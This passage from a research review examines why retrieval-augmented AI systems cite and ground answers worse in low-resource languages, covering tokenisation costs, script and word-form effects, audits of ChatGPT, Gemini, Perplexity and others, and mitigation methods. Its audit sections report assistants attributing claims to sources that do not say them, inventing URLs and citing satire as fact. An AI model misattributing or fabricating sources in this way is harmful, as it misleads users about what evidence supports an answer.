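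Their two entailment models gave a different result. The English model, applied to translations, had an average AUC of 95.6, compared with 94.9 for the multilingual model applied to the original texts. The English model did better in Bengali, Finnish and Japanese, while the multilingual model did better in Telugu and, very narrowly, in Russian. Translation seems to lose some information, but a stronger English judge can make up for it. This 0.7-point difference matters less than the choice of judge in *MEMERAG* or the prompt in Mehrabi and colleagues' study.

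Translation hurt string match more, lowering its average AUC from 80.5 to 75.7, probably in part because a translator can spell the same name differently in the answer and in the passage. A language model may recognise that two spellings refer to the same person, but it could also mistake the difference for an error.

Translation may also hide errors. *MEMERAG*'s judges missed most shifts of nuance in French, and a translator that smooths the wording could make them harder to detect. The risk is greater for languages that machine translation handles less well than Telugu or Bengali. Mehrabi and colleagues tested translating first on translation and summarisation tasks but not on question answering, so their study doesn't show whether translating first is better for checking answers in African languages.

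Keeping the text in its original language and giving the judge English instructions avoids translation errors and the kind of drop that Aya Expanse showed in Yoruba, but the judge must still understand the text. A team that translates should have people label the original answers and sources, then measure the hit and false-alarm rates of the translator and judge together. If the annotators see only the translations, their labels will also miss any error that the translator removed.

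## Resource level, script and tokenisation as predictors of the gap

RAG systems often do worse in low-resource languages, but a shortage of text may not be the direct cause. Many of these languages also have an uncommon script, words with many forms, or a poor fit with the model's tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). The cause matters to developers because replacing a tokeniser or a search index is much easier than finding more text in a language such as Amharic.

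### Why the same text costs more tokens

Most tokenisers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair in a training text into a new token until the vocabulary is full. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate this with the phrase "she shakes shoes". First *s* merges with *h*, then the space merges with *sh*, then *e* merges with *s*. These three merges reduce the phrase from 16 tokens to 9.

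English dominates the training text, so common English words become single tokens while words in other languages are split into several. An Amharic character takes up three bytes, and if the tokeniser never learned to join them, the character becomes three tokens.

In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) built tokenisers that differed only in how much of their training text was French. A French text needed about 1.8 times as many tokens as its English version when the training text contained no French, and 1.17 times as many when a quarter of it was French. Scarce training text is therefore one cause of high token counts, at least when the languages share a script.

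*Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) counts the tokens in 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. The table shows the number of tokens per English token for six of these languages, and each one's class on the 2020 resource scale, where 5 is the highest.

| Language | Resource class | OpenAI o200k | Qwen 2.5 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 5 | 1.91 | 1.54 | 1.45 |
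| Korean | 4 | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.55 |
| Bengali | 3 | 1.69 | 5.32 | 2.09 |
| Swahili | 2 | 1.42 | 1.98 | 1.97 |
| Zulu | 2 | 1.62 | 2.07 | 2.08 |
| Amharic | 2 | 6.76 | 3.83 | 7.69 |

Swahili, Zulu and Amharic are in the same resource class, but with OpenAI's tokeniser Amharic needs more than four times as many tokens as either of the others. Bengali needs three times as many tokens with Qwen's tokeniser as with OpenAI's. Serval found a larger spread for Khmer on translated news, from 2.4 with Gemma 3's tokeniser to 14.3 with Mistral's. Because a language's token counts depend on the tokeniser, a study has to measure them for each model.

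Some studies count tokens per word instead, which can overstate the gap for languages with dense word forms. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared 19 African languages this way and concluded that script matters most, followed by dense word forms like those of Zulu. But one Zulu word often expresses what English says in several, so the whole text has fewer words. With OpenAI's tokeniser, Zulu's ratio to English is 2.26 per word but only 1.62 for the whole text. In Câmara's whole-text counts, Zulu and Kinyarwanda (1.47) need fewer tokens than Igbo (1.75) and Hausa (2.15), whose words are simpler, so much of the apparent effect of dense word forms comes from the measure. The finding about script holds up better, since Amharic needs many more tokens than English by either measure.

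### How many passages fit in the prompt

Suppose a developer reserves 4,000 tokens of the prompt for retrieved passages, and each passage would take 125 tokens in English, or roughly 100 words. The number that fit is

passages = 4,000 / (125 × ratio to English), rounded down.

| Language and tokeniser | Ratio | Tokens per passage | Passages that fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.00 | 125 | 32 |
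| Swahili, OpenAI o200k | 1.42 | 178 | 22 |
| Bengali, OpenAI o200k | 1.69 | 211 | 18 |
| Japanese, OpenAI o200k | 1.91 | 239 | 16 |
| Bengali, Qwen 2.5 | 5.32 | 665 | 6 |
| Amharic, OpenAI o200k | 6.76 | 845 | 4 |

If the retriever ranks the right passage tenth, the model receives it in English, Swahili and Japanese but not in Amharic.

Current models accept far more than 4,000 tokens, so a simple question rarely reaches the limit unless the developer sets a low one to save money. Agents that search repeatedly can still fill the context window. Serval simulated an agent that adds the equivalent of 5,000 English tokens per turn to a 128,000-token window. The window filled up on turn 26 in English and turn 19 in French. At Amharic's ratio of 6.76, it would fill up on turn 4.

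Retrievers often have much tighter input limits. Goworek and Özyiğit cut every document off at 512 tokens. In a language that needs twice as many tokens as English, that holds as much content as 256 English tokens, and the retriever can't use an answer that comes after the cutoff.

### Script, spelling and word forms

Keyword search needs matching words, so it works much better between languages that share a script. When Goworek and Özyiğit searched with English queries, BM25 placed the right Spanish document in the top ten for 30% to 76% of queries, depending on the dataset, but the right Chinese document for only 0% to 7%.

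Languages that share an alphabet can still spell the same name differently. The former Nigerian president Obasanjo is *Ọbásanjọ́* in fully marked Yoruba, and a search for one spelling will miss the other unless the index ignores the marks. But an index that ignores them will also treat *ọkọ* ("husband"), *ọkọ̀* ("vehicle") and *ọkọ́* ("hoe") as the same word.

Computers can store an accented letter as one character or as a plain letter followed by separate marks. A keyword index that doesn't first join the letters and marks would treat the two versions of a word as unrelated, even though they look identical. The difference in storage probably also explains why, in Câmara's results, Vietnamese needs between 3.6 and 4.5 times as many tokens as English with five tokenisers but only 1.47 times as many with Qwen's, which joins letters and marks before it starts. Churchill and Skiena measured a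 ratio of 1.50 for Vietnamese with OpenAI's tokeniser, against Câmara's 3.56.

Different forms of the same word cause similar trouble. In Swahili, *anapanda* ("she plants"), *walipanda* ("they planted") and *hawatapanda* ("they will not plant") share the root *-panda*, but a plain BM25 index stores them as three different words, so one form in a question does not match another in a document. Software that reduces words to their roots would help, but low-resource languages often lack it.

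The same problem affects scoring. If the reference answer is *Helsinki* and a Finnish answer has *Helsingissä* ("in Helsinki"), exact matching marks it wrong. A score based on three-letter sequences gives partial credit, because the answer contains four of the six sequences in *Helsinki*. Both methods underrate a correct answer, so a language with many word forms can appear to have a grounding problem when the fault is in the scoring.

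Benchmark results do not always show these effects clearly. *VisR-Bench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether retrievers could find the right page of a long document when the question was in the document's language. BM25 ranked the right page first for 66% of Czech questions, 54% of French ones, 12% of Japanese ones and 7% of Arabic ones. Czech has far more word forms than French, so BM25 would be expected to do worse on Czech, but it did better. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the documents and may have reused the exact words on the page, which real users would not do.

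Japanese is written without spaces, so a program that splits text at spaces treats a whole phrase as one word. The multilingual dense retriever BGE-M3, which does not need matching words, raised the Japanese score to 58%, which fits this explanation. In Arabic it reached only 11%, and no method scored much above 15%, so the main problem there must be something else. Arabic and Japanese are both in the top resource class, one class above Czech.

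### Statistical links with scores

Goworek and Özyiğit also correlated retrieval quality with the similarity of the query and document languages. The correlation with grammatical similarity ranged from 0.57 to 0.74 for BM25, depending on the dataset, and from 0.57 to 0.66 for Nomic, their best dense retriever. Dense retrieval, which matches by meaning, therefore does not remove the advantage of related languages. But these correlations do not control for the amount of text, and closely related pairs such as English and Spanish also tend to have a lot of text.

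*DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt to separate such factors, testing seven open models on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. The average score rose from 42% in resource class 1 to 70% in class 5. After allowing for differences between models and benchmarks, languages typically differed by 7.8 points on tests of understanding and 8.8 on tests of reasoning.

Adding each language's resource class, script, family and distance from English reduced these differences to 3.5 and 2.1 points. Uppadhyay and colleagues express the reduction as

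R² = 1 − (remaining variance / original variance)

and obtain 79% for understanding and 92% for reasoning. Taken together, these features account for most of the gap between languages.

The 92% may overstate how well these factors would predict a new language's score. Many scripts and language families have only a few languages in the study, so the statistical model can partly fit those languages individually. In a separate check, a different model predicted the scores of languages it had not seen to within about 4 points for understanding and 7 for reasoning. A 7-point error is large when languages typically differ by about 9 points, although some of the error is random noise.

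Most individual features had no clear effect. A one-standard-deviation rise in resource class added 3.7 points on reasoning, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 7, but had no clear effect on understanding. The strongest predictor was how closely a model's internal representation of a language resembled its representation of English, which added 6.5 points on understanding and 9.4 on reasoning. That resemblance probably depends on how much text in that language the model was trained on. If so, controlling for it would hide part of the effect of resource level.

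The number of tokens needed to encode a language had no clear average effect in *DEPART*, but on reasoning tasks its effect varied by about 6 points between models. Other studies disagree with each other. *The Token Tax* (2025) found lower accuracy in languages that needed more tokens per word, across 16 African languages, but warns that the amount or quality of training text could explain the link. Somide found almost no correlation (0.04) between the number of tokens needed and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages. Wolof needed few tokens but scored 37%, while Amharic needed by far the most and scored 59%. Somide concludes that the two are unrelated, but with 15 languages the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5.

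None of these accuracy studies tested retrieval or citation. Thoresen and Smart provide the closest evidence on grounding, but their four languages are all Germanic and use the Latin alphabet. All five of their models produced unsupported text more often in Danish than in German. German has more complex word forms, and Churchill and Skiena list Danish among the languages that tokenisers handle efficiently, so neither word forms nor tokenisation explains the result well. The amount of text in each language does, although the detector may also make more mistakes in Danish.

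Resource level predicts some of the results already described less well. In XBCP, agents found less of the evidence in Japanese than in Swahili. In XOR-AttriQA, Telugu ranks first or last depending on which answers are counted, so its result fits almost any explanation. In the tests by Ki and colleagues, Swahili had a larger citation loss than Bengali, which does fit resource level and is hard to explain by script or token count. Swahili uses the Latin alphabet, and Qwen's tokeniser uses 2.7 times as many tokens for Bengali as for Swahili, yet both Qwen models lost more accuracy in Swahili.

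### Why the causes are hard to separate

Most studies, including Ki and colleagues' study of eight languages, cover too few languages to test these predictors reliably. For Qwen-3 8B, the rank correlation between citation loss and resource class is about −0.47, so losses tend to be larger in lower classes. The correlation between citation loss and token count is about 0.43, using Câmara's counts for Qwen 2.5. Both could plausibly be due to chance, because with eight languages a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.74 in either direction to make chance an unlikely explanation. Testing more questions would make each language's score more precise but would not make up for the small number of languages.

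According to *When Does Mixing Help?* (2026), mMARCO, a widely used retrieval benchmark, also has no languages from the three lowest resource classes. It therefore cannot measure how well retrieval works in languages with very little text.

The properties also tend to occur together because some cause others. Scarce text leads to a poor tokeniser vocabulary, as Serval's experiment shows, and to poor machine translation, because translation systems learn from the same limited text. If a retriever misses a document translated into Zulu, the cause may be the retriever's handling of Zulu or the quality of the translation. Annotators rated XBCP's Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof translations lower than its European ones, so either could explain a miss in those three languages.

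Adjusting for an automatic quality score only partly solves the problem. In Goworek and Özyiğit's comparison of translation systems, Arabic, Japanese and Chinese scored well below Spanish and French despite having plenty of text. They attribute this to weaknesses in both the translation systems and the scores. A low score in a non-Latin script may therefore reflect flaws in the scoring tool as much as flaws in the translation.

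### A study that could separate them

A better study would cover several dozen languages, chosen so that resource level, script and tokenisation vary independently. At each resource level, it would need some languages that take few tokens per word and some that take many. The languages with little text would need to include both Latin and other scripts. Languages written in two scripts are especially useful because they allow a comparison of scripts within one language, although the amount of text in each script still differs. Bambara, for example, needs about twice as many tokens per word as English when written in Latin script and nine times as many in N'Ko, according to Somide.

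Every language should have the same questions and documents, translated by people. A second set written by native speakers would show whether the results also hold for original text. Where machine translation is unavoidable, researchers could machine-translate the English documents into Zulu and back, then rerun the English test. Any drop in the score would give a rough estimate of the damage from translation, probably too high because the text was translated twice.

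Researchers could then fit a model such as

score = model + question + *a* × log(text) + *b* × script + *c* × word forms + *d* × token cost + *e* × translation quality + language + error

separately for evidence recall, accuracy in the oracle setting and human-rated citation support. Script might matter a great deal for keyword search and very little once the model has the right passage, and one combined score would hide this. The "language" term covers anything about a language that the listed properties miss.

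The effect of token count is hard to separate from that of resource level, because the number of tokens needed for a passage depends partly on how much text is available in its language. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a study of maths problems, measures how far each model's token count in a language differs from the average across models. For Bengali, Qwen's count would be well above average and OpenAI's well below. If models consistently did worse in the languages that their own tokenisers handle unusually badly, token count would be a likely cause, since the amount of text that exists in a language is the same for every model. However, the companies may have trained on different amounts of it. A firmer test would be to train two otherwise identical models on the same text with different tokenisers.

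## Citations from deployed assistants in languages other than English

In a controlled test, researchers choose the documents and know which model processes them. With products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, the company chooses the model, the search engine, the web index and how links appear, so researchers can only audit them from outside, by asking questions and recording the answers and links. Most audits of sourcing record which sites an assistant cites, but few check whether the pages support the answer.

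### Whether the sources support the answers

The main exception is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study run by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. Most of the languages, such as German and Spanish, have plenty of digital text. Georgian, Lithuanian and Ukrainian have less, though far more than Wolof or Yoruba.

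In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions, translated where necessary, to the free version of each assistant, including how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The prompts included a request to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks for the test.

The journalists judged whether the sources supported the claims in each answer. An answer with no link to a specific page counted as having a significant issue. The table gives their ratings for all languages together, as percentages calculated from the EBU's published counts. The remaining answers were rated "don't know".

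| Assistant | No sourcing issues | Some issues | Significant issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 60 | 23 | 15 |
| Perplexity | 54 | 29 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 40 | 35 | 24 |
| Gemini | 15 | 13 | 72 |

Of the 2,709 answers, 31% had a significant sourcing issue. Gemini produced more than half of these, and the rate for the other three assistants together was 18%. In 54% of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to Radio France" but linked to a different site or to nothing. Asking the assistants to use the broadcaster's reporting may have encouraged this, so the problem could be less common with ordinary questions.

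Each broadcaster rated answers in one language, except Finland's Yle, which worked in Finnish and Swedish. Across the resulting 23 sets of ratings, the share of answers with a significant sourcing issue ranged from 14% to 51%. If every set had the same underlying rate, then with about 120 answers per set, chance alone would put nearly all of the shares between about 22% and 40%, so some of the differences are probably real.

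These differences may have little to do with language, however. Some journalists may have been stricter than others, and some broadcasters' websites may be easier for an assistant to search. The EBU warns that it did not design the study to compare languages. Four of the sets were in English and three each in French and German, so one could estimate how much of the spread has other causes by comparing broadcasters that share a language.

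The EBU (2025) says in its press release that the problem "is not tied to language, market or AI assistant". Journalists found significant problems in every language and with every assistant, but the problems may not have been equally common in every language, and Gemini's results show that they were not equally common among assistants.

When the Georgian broadcaster asked Perplexity in Georgian whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not. Such errors could be more common in low-resource languages, where a search is more likely to find nothing. The broadcaster also reported that most answers relied on English-language summaries, even though the prompt had asked for the broadcaster's own reporting.

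In 2025, the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (Advanced Television, July 2026) still quoted the 2025 results. Those results come from older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and current assistants may do better.

### Answers with no sources at all

The EBU found that assistants were significantly more likely to include at least one link when the question was in English. Because this comparison only counts links, it isn't affected by differences in how strictly journalists judge responses. The English-language broadcasters include the BBC and NPR, and their unusually prominent websites may explain part of the gap.

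A similar gap appears in newer models. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. In June 2026 they asked each chatbot 20 questions about elections in each of ten US states, in English and in Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers.

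Fifteen of the questions for each state were practical, such as whether the user could vote by mail. The other five were leading questions about disputed claims, such as why a state uses ballot drop boxes despite evidence of people abusing them. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Questions | Result | English | Spanish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practical | Accurate and complete | 71 | 55 |
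| Practical | Outdated or inaccurate | 12 | 18 |
| Disputed claims | Refuted the claim | 91 | 89 |
| Disputed claims | Directed the user to official sources | 81 | 69 |
| Disputed claims | No linked source | about 3 | about 17 |

On disputed claims, the chatbots were about equally accurate in both languages, but Spanish answers were much more likely to lack a linked source. Every chatbot except Muse Spark showed this pattern. Spanish speakers usually got sound answers but had less chance to check them.

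On practical questions, the chatbots cited similar types of site in both languages, and government sites received 60% of all citations. But their Spanish answers were less accurate. About 64% of the decline came from answers that contained no errors but were unclear or left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 7 percentage points lower in Spanish than in English, while Gemini, DeepSeek and Muse Spark each dropped by more than 20 points.

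Chatbots can cite similar types of site but different pages. De la Fuente and colleagues sorted the sources by type but did not test whether those sources supported the answers. The chatbots may have found less detailed pages in Spanish, or they may have found good pages and left out details when writing.

Practical answers with no sources were much worse. Only about a third were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. De la Fuente and colleagues say this is probably because the model had not searched the web. If so, deciding whether to search is a separate step where a system can fail, and tests that always supply documents cannot detect that failure.

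In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) put mental health questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, the AI-written summary that appears above search results. Native speakers translated three of the questions into Spanish, Japanese, Ukrainian, Hindi, Nepali and Twi. One asked how doctors diagnose depression, and another asked for help with suicidal thoughts. Spanish is among the languages with the most digital text, and some of the others have far less.

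For these three questions, the products cited an average of 12.3 sources in English, 11.2 in Spanish and 7.1 in Twi. ChatGPT's average fell from 17.5 in English to 4.3 in Twi, and a third of its Twi answers had no sources. The pattern does not simply follow resource level, because ChatGPT also gave no sources in 23% of its Japanese answers, and Google gave none in 30% of its Hindi ones. Perplexity averaged between 8.6 and 10.2 sources in all seven languages, but it displays a fixed number, so its steady average is little evidence of their quality.

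The sample is small. Each product answered each question ten times per language, including five times with an added request to list its sources. The figure for ChatGPT in Twi represents about 10 answers out of 30, and a single question that never produced sources could account for all of them.

### Local and foreign sources

A correct citation may be of little use if it leads to a page about another country's health service. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, measured how often Google's AI Overviews cited sites from the user's own country. In May 2026 they ran 120 popular health searches in English with the location set to each of 11 countries, and for four of those countries they also ran the searches in another language.

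When the location was Japan, 16.6% of the citations went to Japanese sites for searches in English and 57.5% for searches in Japanese. For South Korea, switching from English to Korean raised the share of local sites from 2.7% to 36.4%. Zha and Chang report similar increases for Singapore and Malaysia. However, they list translations only into Chinese, Korean and Japanese, so the Malaysian searches were apparently not in Malay.

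The study also covered Baidu, China's largest search engine, but only in Chinese, so differences between Baidu and Google could come from the product, the country or the language.

When searches were in English, only 2.3% of citations in India and 0.2% in Nigeria were to local sites. Zha and Chang did not test Hindi, Hausa or Yoruba, so their results don't show whether searching in a local language would raise those shares. Searching in a language with few web pages might not produce the increase seen with Japanese and Korean.

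The measure misses some useful sources. Zha and Chang identified local sites mainly by country endings such as .jp, so they would miss a Nigerian site ending in .com. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar count, then added pages whose web addresses contained signs of the user's language, such as a language code. This raised the share of suitable sources from 11.3% to 46.2% for Spanish and from 2.5% to 37.6% for Twi. A web address is an imperfect guide to a page's language, and the Twi figure needs particular caution because "tw" is the standard code for both Twi and Taiwan.

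Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* that the choice of source affects accuracy. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reporting. The questions were in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and came from articles that the BBC's local journalists had written in those languages. Accuracy was 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other languages.

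When answering Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the models used English sources, whose details differed from those in the Hindi article. Across all six languages, more than 70% of the errors came from failing to retrieve the right source. In XBCP, too, retrieval caused most of the low-resource loss.

The comparison with Wikipedia is weaker evidence than it looks because it compares one very large site with each Hindi outlet separately. Hindi outlets could still have received more citations in total. The questions also depend on details in particular BBC articles. If search engines index the BBC's Hindi pages less completely than those of its other services, accuracy in Hindi would be lower even without a general preference for English.

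Using more local sources does not always make answers more accurate. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of the responses contained a false claim or failed to answer. The researchers blame low-quality sources and state-controlled narratives in those languages.

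### The languages with almost no audits

Twi and Nepali are the only languages in these sourcing audits that the researchers class as low-resource. The sample for each is 90 answers to the same three questions. Nguyen and colleagues counted and classified the sources but did not check whether they supported the answers. The EBU's journalists checked this, but not in any language with as little text as Twi. The audits therefore give no estimate of how often a cited page supports an answer in a low-resource language.

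Other work on African users covers only part of the problem. African Arguments' *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible* reports that 7.2% of ChatGPT's citations came from the affected country and 70.9% from the UN or other multilateral organisations. All the questions were in English, so the result doesn't show how ChatGPT cites sources when answering in African languages. AfricTivistes, a network of pro-democracy activists, found that only 21% of the answers five chatbots gave to election questions were fully correct. It warns of greater risks in local languages, but its figures measure accuracy, not sourcing.

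Chaka tested how well seven free chatbots could write in isiZulu, Sesotho, Yoruba, Māori and Mi'kmaq, an Indigenous language of North America. Chatbots need this ability to give useful cited answers, but testing it provides no information about the sources they cite.

Research on shopping and brands has not filled the gap. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) compares the sites that assistants cite for shopping questions in English, Chinese, Japanese, German, French and Spanish. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) extends this kind of audit to the Nordic and Baltic countries, Poland and other parts of Central and Eastern Europe.

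### Live products and controlled tests

Audits can reveal failures that controlled tests exclude by design. When Choi and colleagues gave models the same translated passages in nine languages, the models chose much the same sources in each. In the election audit, Spanish answers were several times more likely to have no source. Both studies tested Gemini 3.5 Flash. Their questions were very different, but the contrast suggests that some of the loss in citation quality for users occurs before the model has any passages to choose from.

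Audits also include sources that no researcher would put in a test collection. In the EBU study, some assistants cited satire as fact or invented URLs, including URLs on the broadcasters' own sites.

The disadvantage of auditing a deployed assistant is that the auditor usually can't tell which part of the product caused an error. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) concerns which products an AI search service recommends when asked the same question in different languages. The leading alternative explanation for its results is that the language affects only which documents the service retrieves. The researchers could not rule this out because the service showed no citations. Even when a service does show citations, an auditor sees only the cited pages, not the ones the service retrieved but didn't use or failed to find.

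A live product can also change during an audit. Around 2 February 2026, during the research for States United's *AI and Elections*, Google replaced some of its written answers with lists of links. The change affected election questions more than others. A comparison between languages would be misleading if researchers tested one language before such a change and the other after it.

De la Fuente and colleagues reached five of their six chatbots through developer APIs, which may lack the instructions and filters of the public apps. They also asked each question only once per language, although a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Nguyen and colleagues used the public products and repeated every question, but they had to record the sources by hand, which limited them to three questions in most languages.

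Auditors studying a language such as Twi could avoid some of these problems by asking each question in Twi and English on the same day, repeating it, and saving the cited pages as well as their addresses. Twi speakers could then apply the "according to" test to the answers. This would show how often the sources support the answers, but auditors would still need the company's own records to tell whether the search engine or the model caused the errors.

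## Methods that narrow the gap

Developers can search more widely, make the retrieved passages easier for the model to read, or choose citations more carefully. Human raters have checked whether the sources support the answers for only one method, which picks the passage most likely to support an answer and was tested on XOR-AttriQA. The other papers measured only how well the answers matched reference answers.

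### Finding more of the evidence

#### Searching in several languages

Ranaldi, Haddow and Birch (2026), in *Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive Question Answering Task*, compared ways of searching Wikipedia on three question-answering datasets. They gave GPT-4o, Command-R and Llama-3-8B the top five passages and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer.

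Searching all of a dataset's languages, rather than only the user's, raised average accuracy by 5 to 7 points, depending on the model. The gain was about 4 points in high-resource languages and 7 to 8 points in those the paper classes as low-resource, whose Wikipedias are less likely to contain the answer.

Searching all the languages also usually beat searching only English and the user's language, but not for GPT-4o on MKQA or for Llama on MLQA. However, when the passages were in a mixture of languages, the models answered in the wrong language more often, and Llama became sensitive to the order of the passages.

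#### Combining the question with its translation

Translating a question into English gives access to more evidence but can lose local names that would match the right page. Park and colleagues' method, DELTA, combines the original question and its English translation in one query. A language model translates the question and adds likely Wikipedia titles, alternative names and a short hint about the place. A classifier then estimates how likely the question is to concern a particular culture.

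The query normally contains the English version twice and the original once. Repeating a version gives it more weight in the search. If the confidence reaches 0.6, the query contains the original twice and the English once, and from 0.85 it contains the original three times. For a Korean question about when South Korea last had the Olympics, searching with the plain English translation retrieved a passage on Korean athletes and led to the answer 1988. The combined query retrieved a passage on Games held in Korea and led to the correct answer, 2018.

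Park and colleagues tested the method on 2,827 MKQA questions in eight languages. The table shows average scores on three-letter sequences for the seven languages other than English, calculated from their results.

| Method | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-v3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original question, passages untranslated | 48.6 | 41.7 | 43.3 |
| Original question, passages translated into English | 47.0 | 42.6 | 49.4 |
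| Original question, translations with quality scores | 49.0 | 44.3 | 47.9 |
| Question translated into English | 58.8 | 52.8 | 55.3 |
| Combined query (DELTA) | 62.7 | 56.2 | 58.0 |

The gains look large, but the combined query's scores are suspiciously similar across languages. With Qwen, they fall between 62.4 and 63.3 in all seven languages, while the original question's scores range from 37.5 in Chinese to 63.8 in German. Better retrieval alone is unlikely to make scores in Chinese, Thai and German nearly equal. The models may have answered in English and been scored against English reference answers. The paper describes its prompts as enforcing "concise English outputs", although the printed template asks for the user's language. If the answers were in English, much of the gain comes from avoiding the harder task of writing in Thai or Korean, and a Thai speaker might be unable to use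 the answers.

The retrieval results do not depend on the language of the answer. For 1,235 of the 16,828 questions (7%), the combined query found the needed page when the English translation had missed it, usually near the top of the results. But Park and colleagues do not report how often the translation found a page that the combined query missed, so the net gain is unknown.

The method adds language-model calls for every question. The published time per question is slightly shorter than for plain translation, but it seems to include only the time spent writing the answer.

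Local names can also skew the search. When asked in Korean who was president during the Korean War, the system answered Syngman Rhee, South Korea's president, but the dataset listed Truman and Eisenhower as the correct answers. A Korean user could well have meant Rhee, and the mismatch arises partly because MKQA translates its questions from English.

#### Retraining the reranker

To correct language bias in rerankers, Wang and colleagues propose LAURA, which trains the reranker to recognize passages that lead to good answers. For each training question, they grouped 100 retrieved passages by language, as in their test of reranker bias. Four language models answered the question using up to five passages per language, then using single passages from the languages that had produced the best answers. They labeled a passage as a positive example if the answers based on it contained, on average,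 more than 80% of the reference answer's three-letter sequences.

This produced 18,360 examples, but the gain was only the one to two points already mentioned. Retraining a reranker on its own top choices gave no improvement, and using a general multilingual dataset made the answers slightly worse, so the choice of examples seems to matter. Nearly all the extra work comes before deployment, because the retrained reranker is no larger than the original.

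The method could work less well for citations, because an irrelevant passage can look useful when a model already knows the answer. It could also work less well in languages such as Yoruba. If none of the four models reads Yoruba well, a good Yoruba passage can look useless, and the reranker would learn to rank it low.

### Making the passages easier to use

#### Translating the passages or the question

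Ranaldi and colleagues also propose CrossRAG, which searches in all languages, translates the retrieved passages into English with Google Translate, and asks the model to answer in the user's language. Compared with leaving the passages untranslated, it raised average accuracy by 3.5 points for GPT-4o, 2.9 for Llama and 2.2 for Command-R. In the low-resource languages, the gains were 3.7, 4.1 and 5.0 points, respectively. Command-R's overall gain is smaller than its gain in either the high- or the low-resource group, possibly because some languages belong to neither.

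CrossRAG also produced more answers in the right language and was less sensitive to passage order. Using GPT-4o as the translator added another 1 to 4 points, so translation quality matters.

Translating only the question takes less computation, because the system translates one sentence instead of up to five passages. This method scored 5 to 17 points below CrossRAG in tests by Ranaldi and colleagues, but Park and colleagues found question translation 6 to 12 points ahead.

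The two studies used different retrievers, models and languages, but the language of the answer may explain much of the conflict. A model that receives an English question and English passages is likely to answer in English. That answer scores badly against a Korean reference and well against an English one. For a fair comparison, both systems would need to answer in Korean, and Korean speakers would need to judge the results.

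Translating the question also limits the search to English, so it cannot find a fact that only a Swahili page contains. A system that must cover local subjects would still need to search pages in the original language.

Another option is to train the model to follow instructions across languages, so that it can answer without translation. After such training, Llama's accuracy in low-resource languages rose from 44.0% to 45.2% on MKQA and from 38.7% to 43.6% on MLQA. CrossRAG did better on MKQA (46.7%) but worse on MLQA (41.9%).

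#### Attaching translation-quality scores

Translation can remove information needed to answer a question. In one example from Moon and colleagues, an English passage explained that people sometimes use "Scandinavia" as a synonym for the Nordic countries, although the terms are distinct within those countries. The Korean translation kept the distinction but did not mention that people sometimes use the terms as synonyms.

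The QTT-RAG method flags translation problems for the model without rewriting the passage. Llama-3.1-8B grades each translation from 0 to 5 for meaning, grammar and fluency. The prompt includes the grades and an instruction to rely first on passages originally written in the user's language, then on the best translations.

The table shows averages of the published scores for six models with 2.4 to 14 billion parameters. These scores again measure three-letter sequences. The filter drops a translation if all three of its grades are below 3.5.

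| Test | Translation only | With quality scores | With filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean, XOR-TyDi | 38.5 | 40.8 | 39.3 |
| Korean, MKQA | 31.1 | 36.6 | 32.5 |
| Finnish, XOR-TyDi | 56.1 | 58.4 | 59.4 |
| Chinese, MKQA | 29.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 |

Quality scores helped most in Korean, while the simple filter did slightly better in Finnish. There was little room for improvement in Chinese, because only 5% of the passages needed translation, compared with 23% for Korean on the same dataset.

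A gain of more than 5 points on Korean MKQA is surprisingly large when fewer than a quarter of the passages have a score. Some of the gain may come from the instruction to prefer original Korean passages. Running the same prompt with random grades would show how much the grades themselves contribute.

The method needs one extra model call for every translated passage. In a language such as Wolof, a small grader may be as unreliable as the translator it grades.

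#### Training a model to search in stages

*CroSearch-R1* (Qi, Mo and colleagues, 2026) trains the model to decide when it needs more evidence. The first search covers the user's language, the second covers all the languages, and any later ones cover English. The system translates foreign passages into the user's language. The model then condenses them into short statements of fact and compares these with what it found first.

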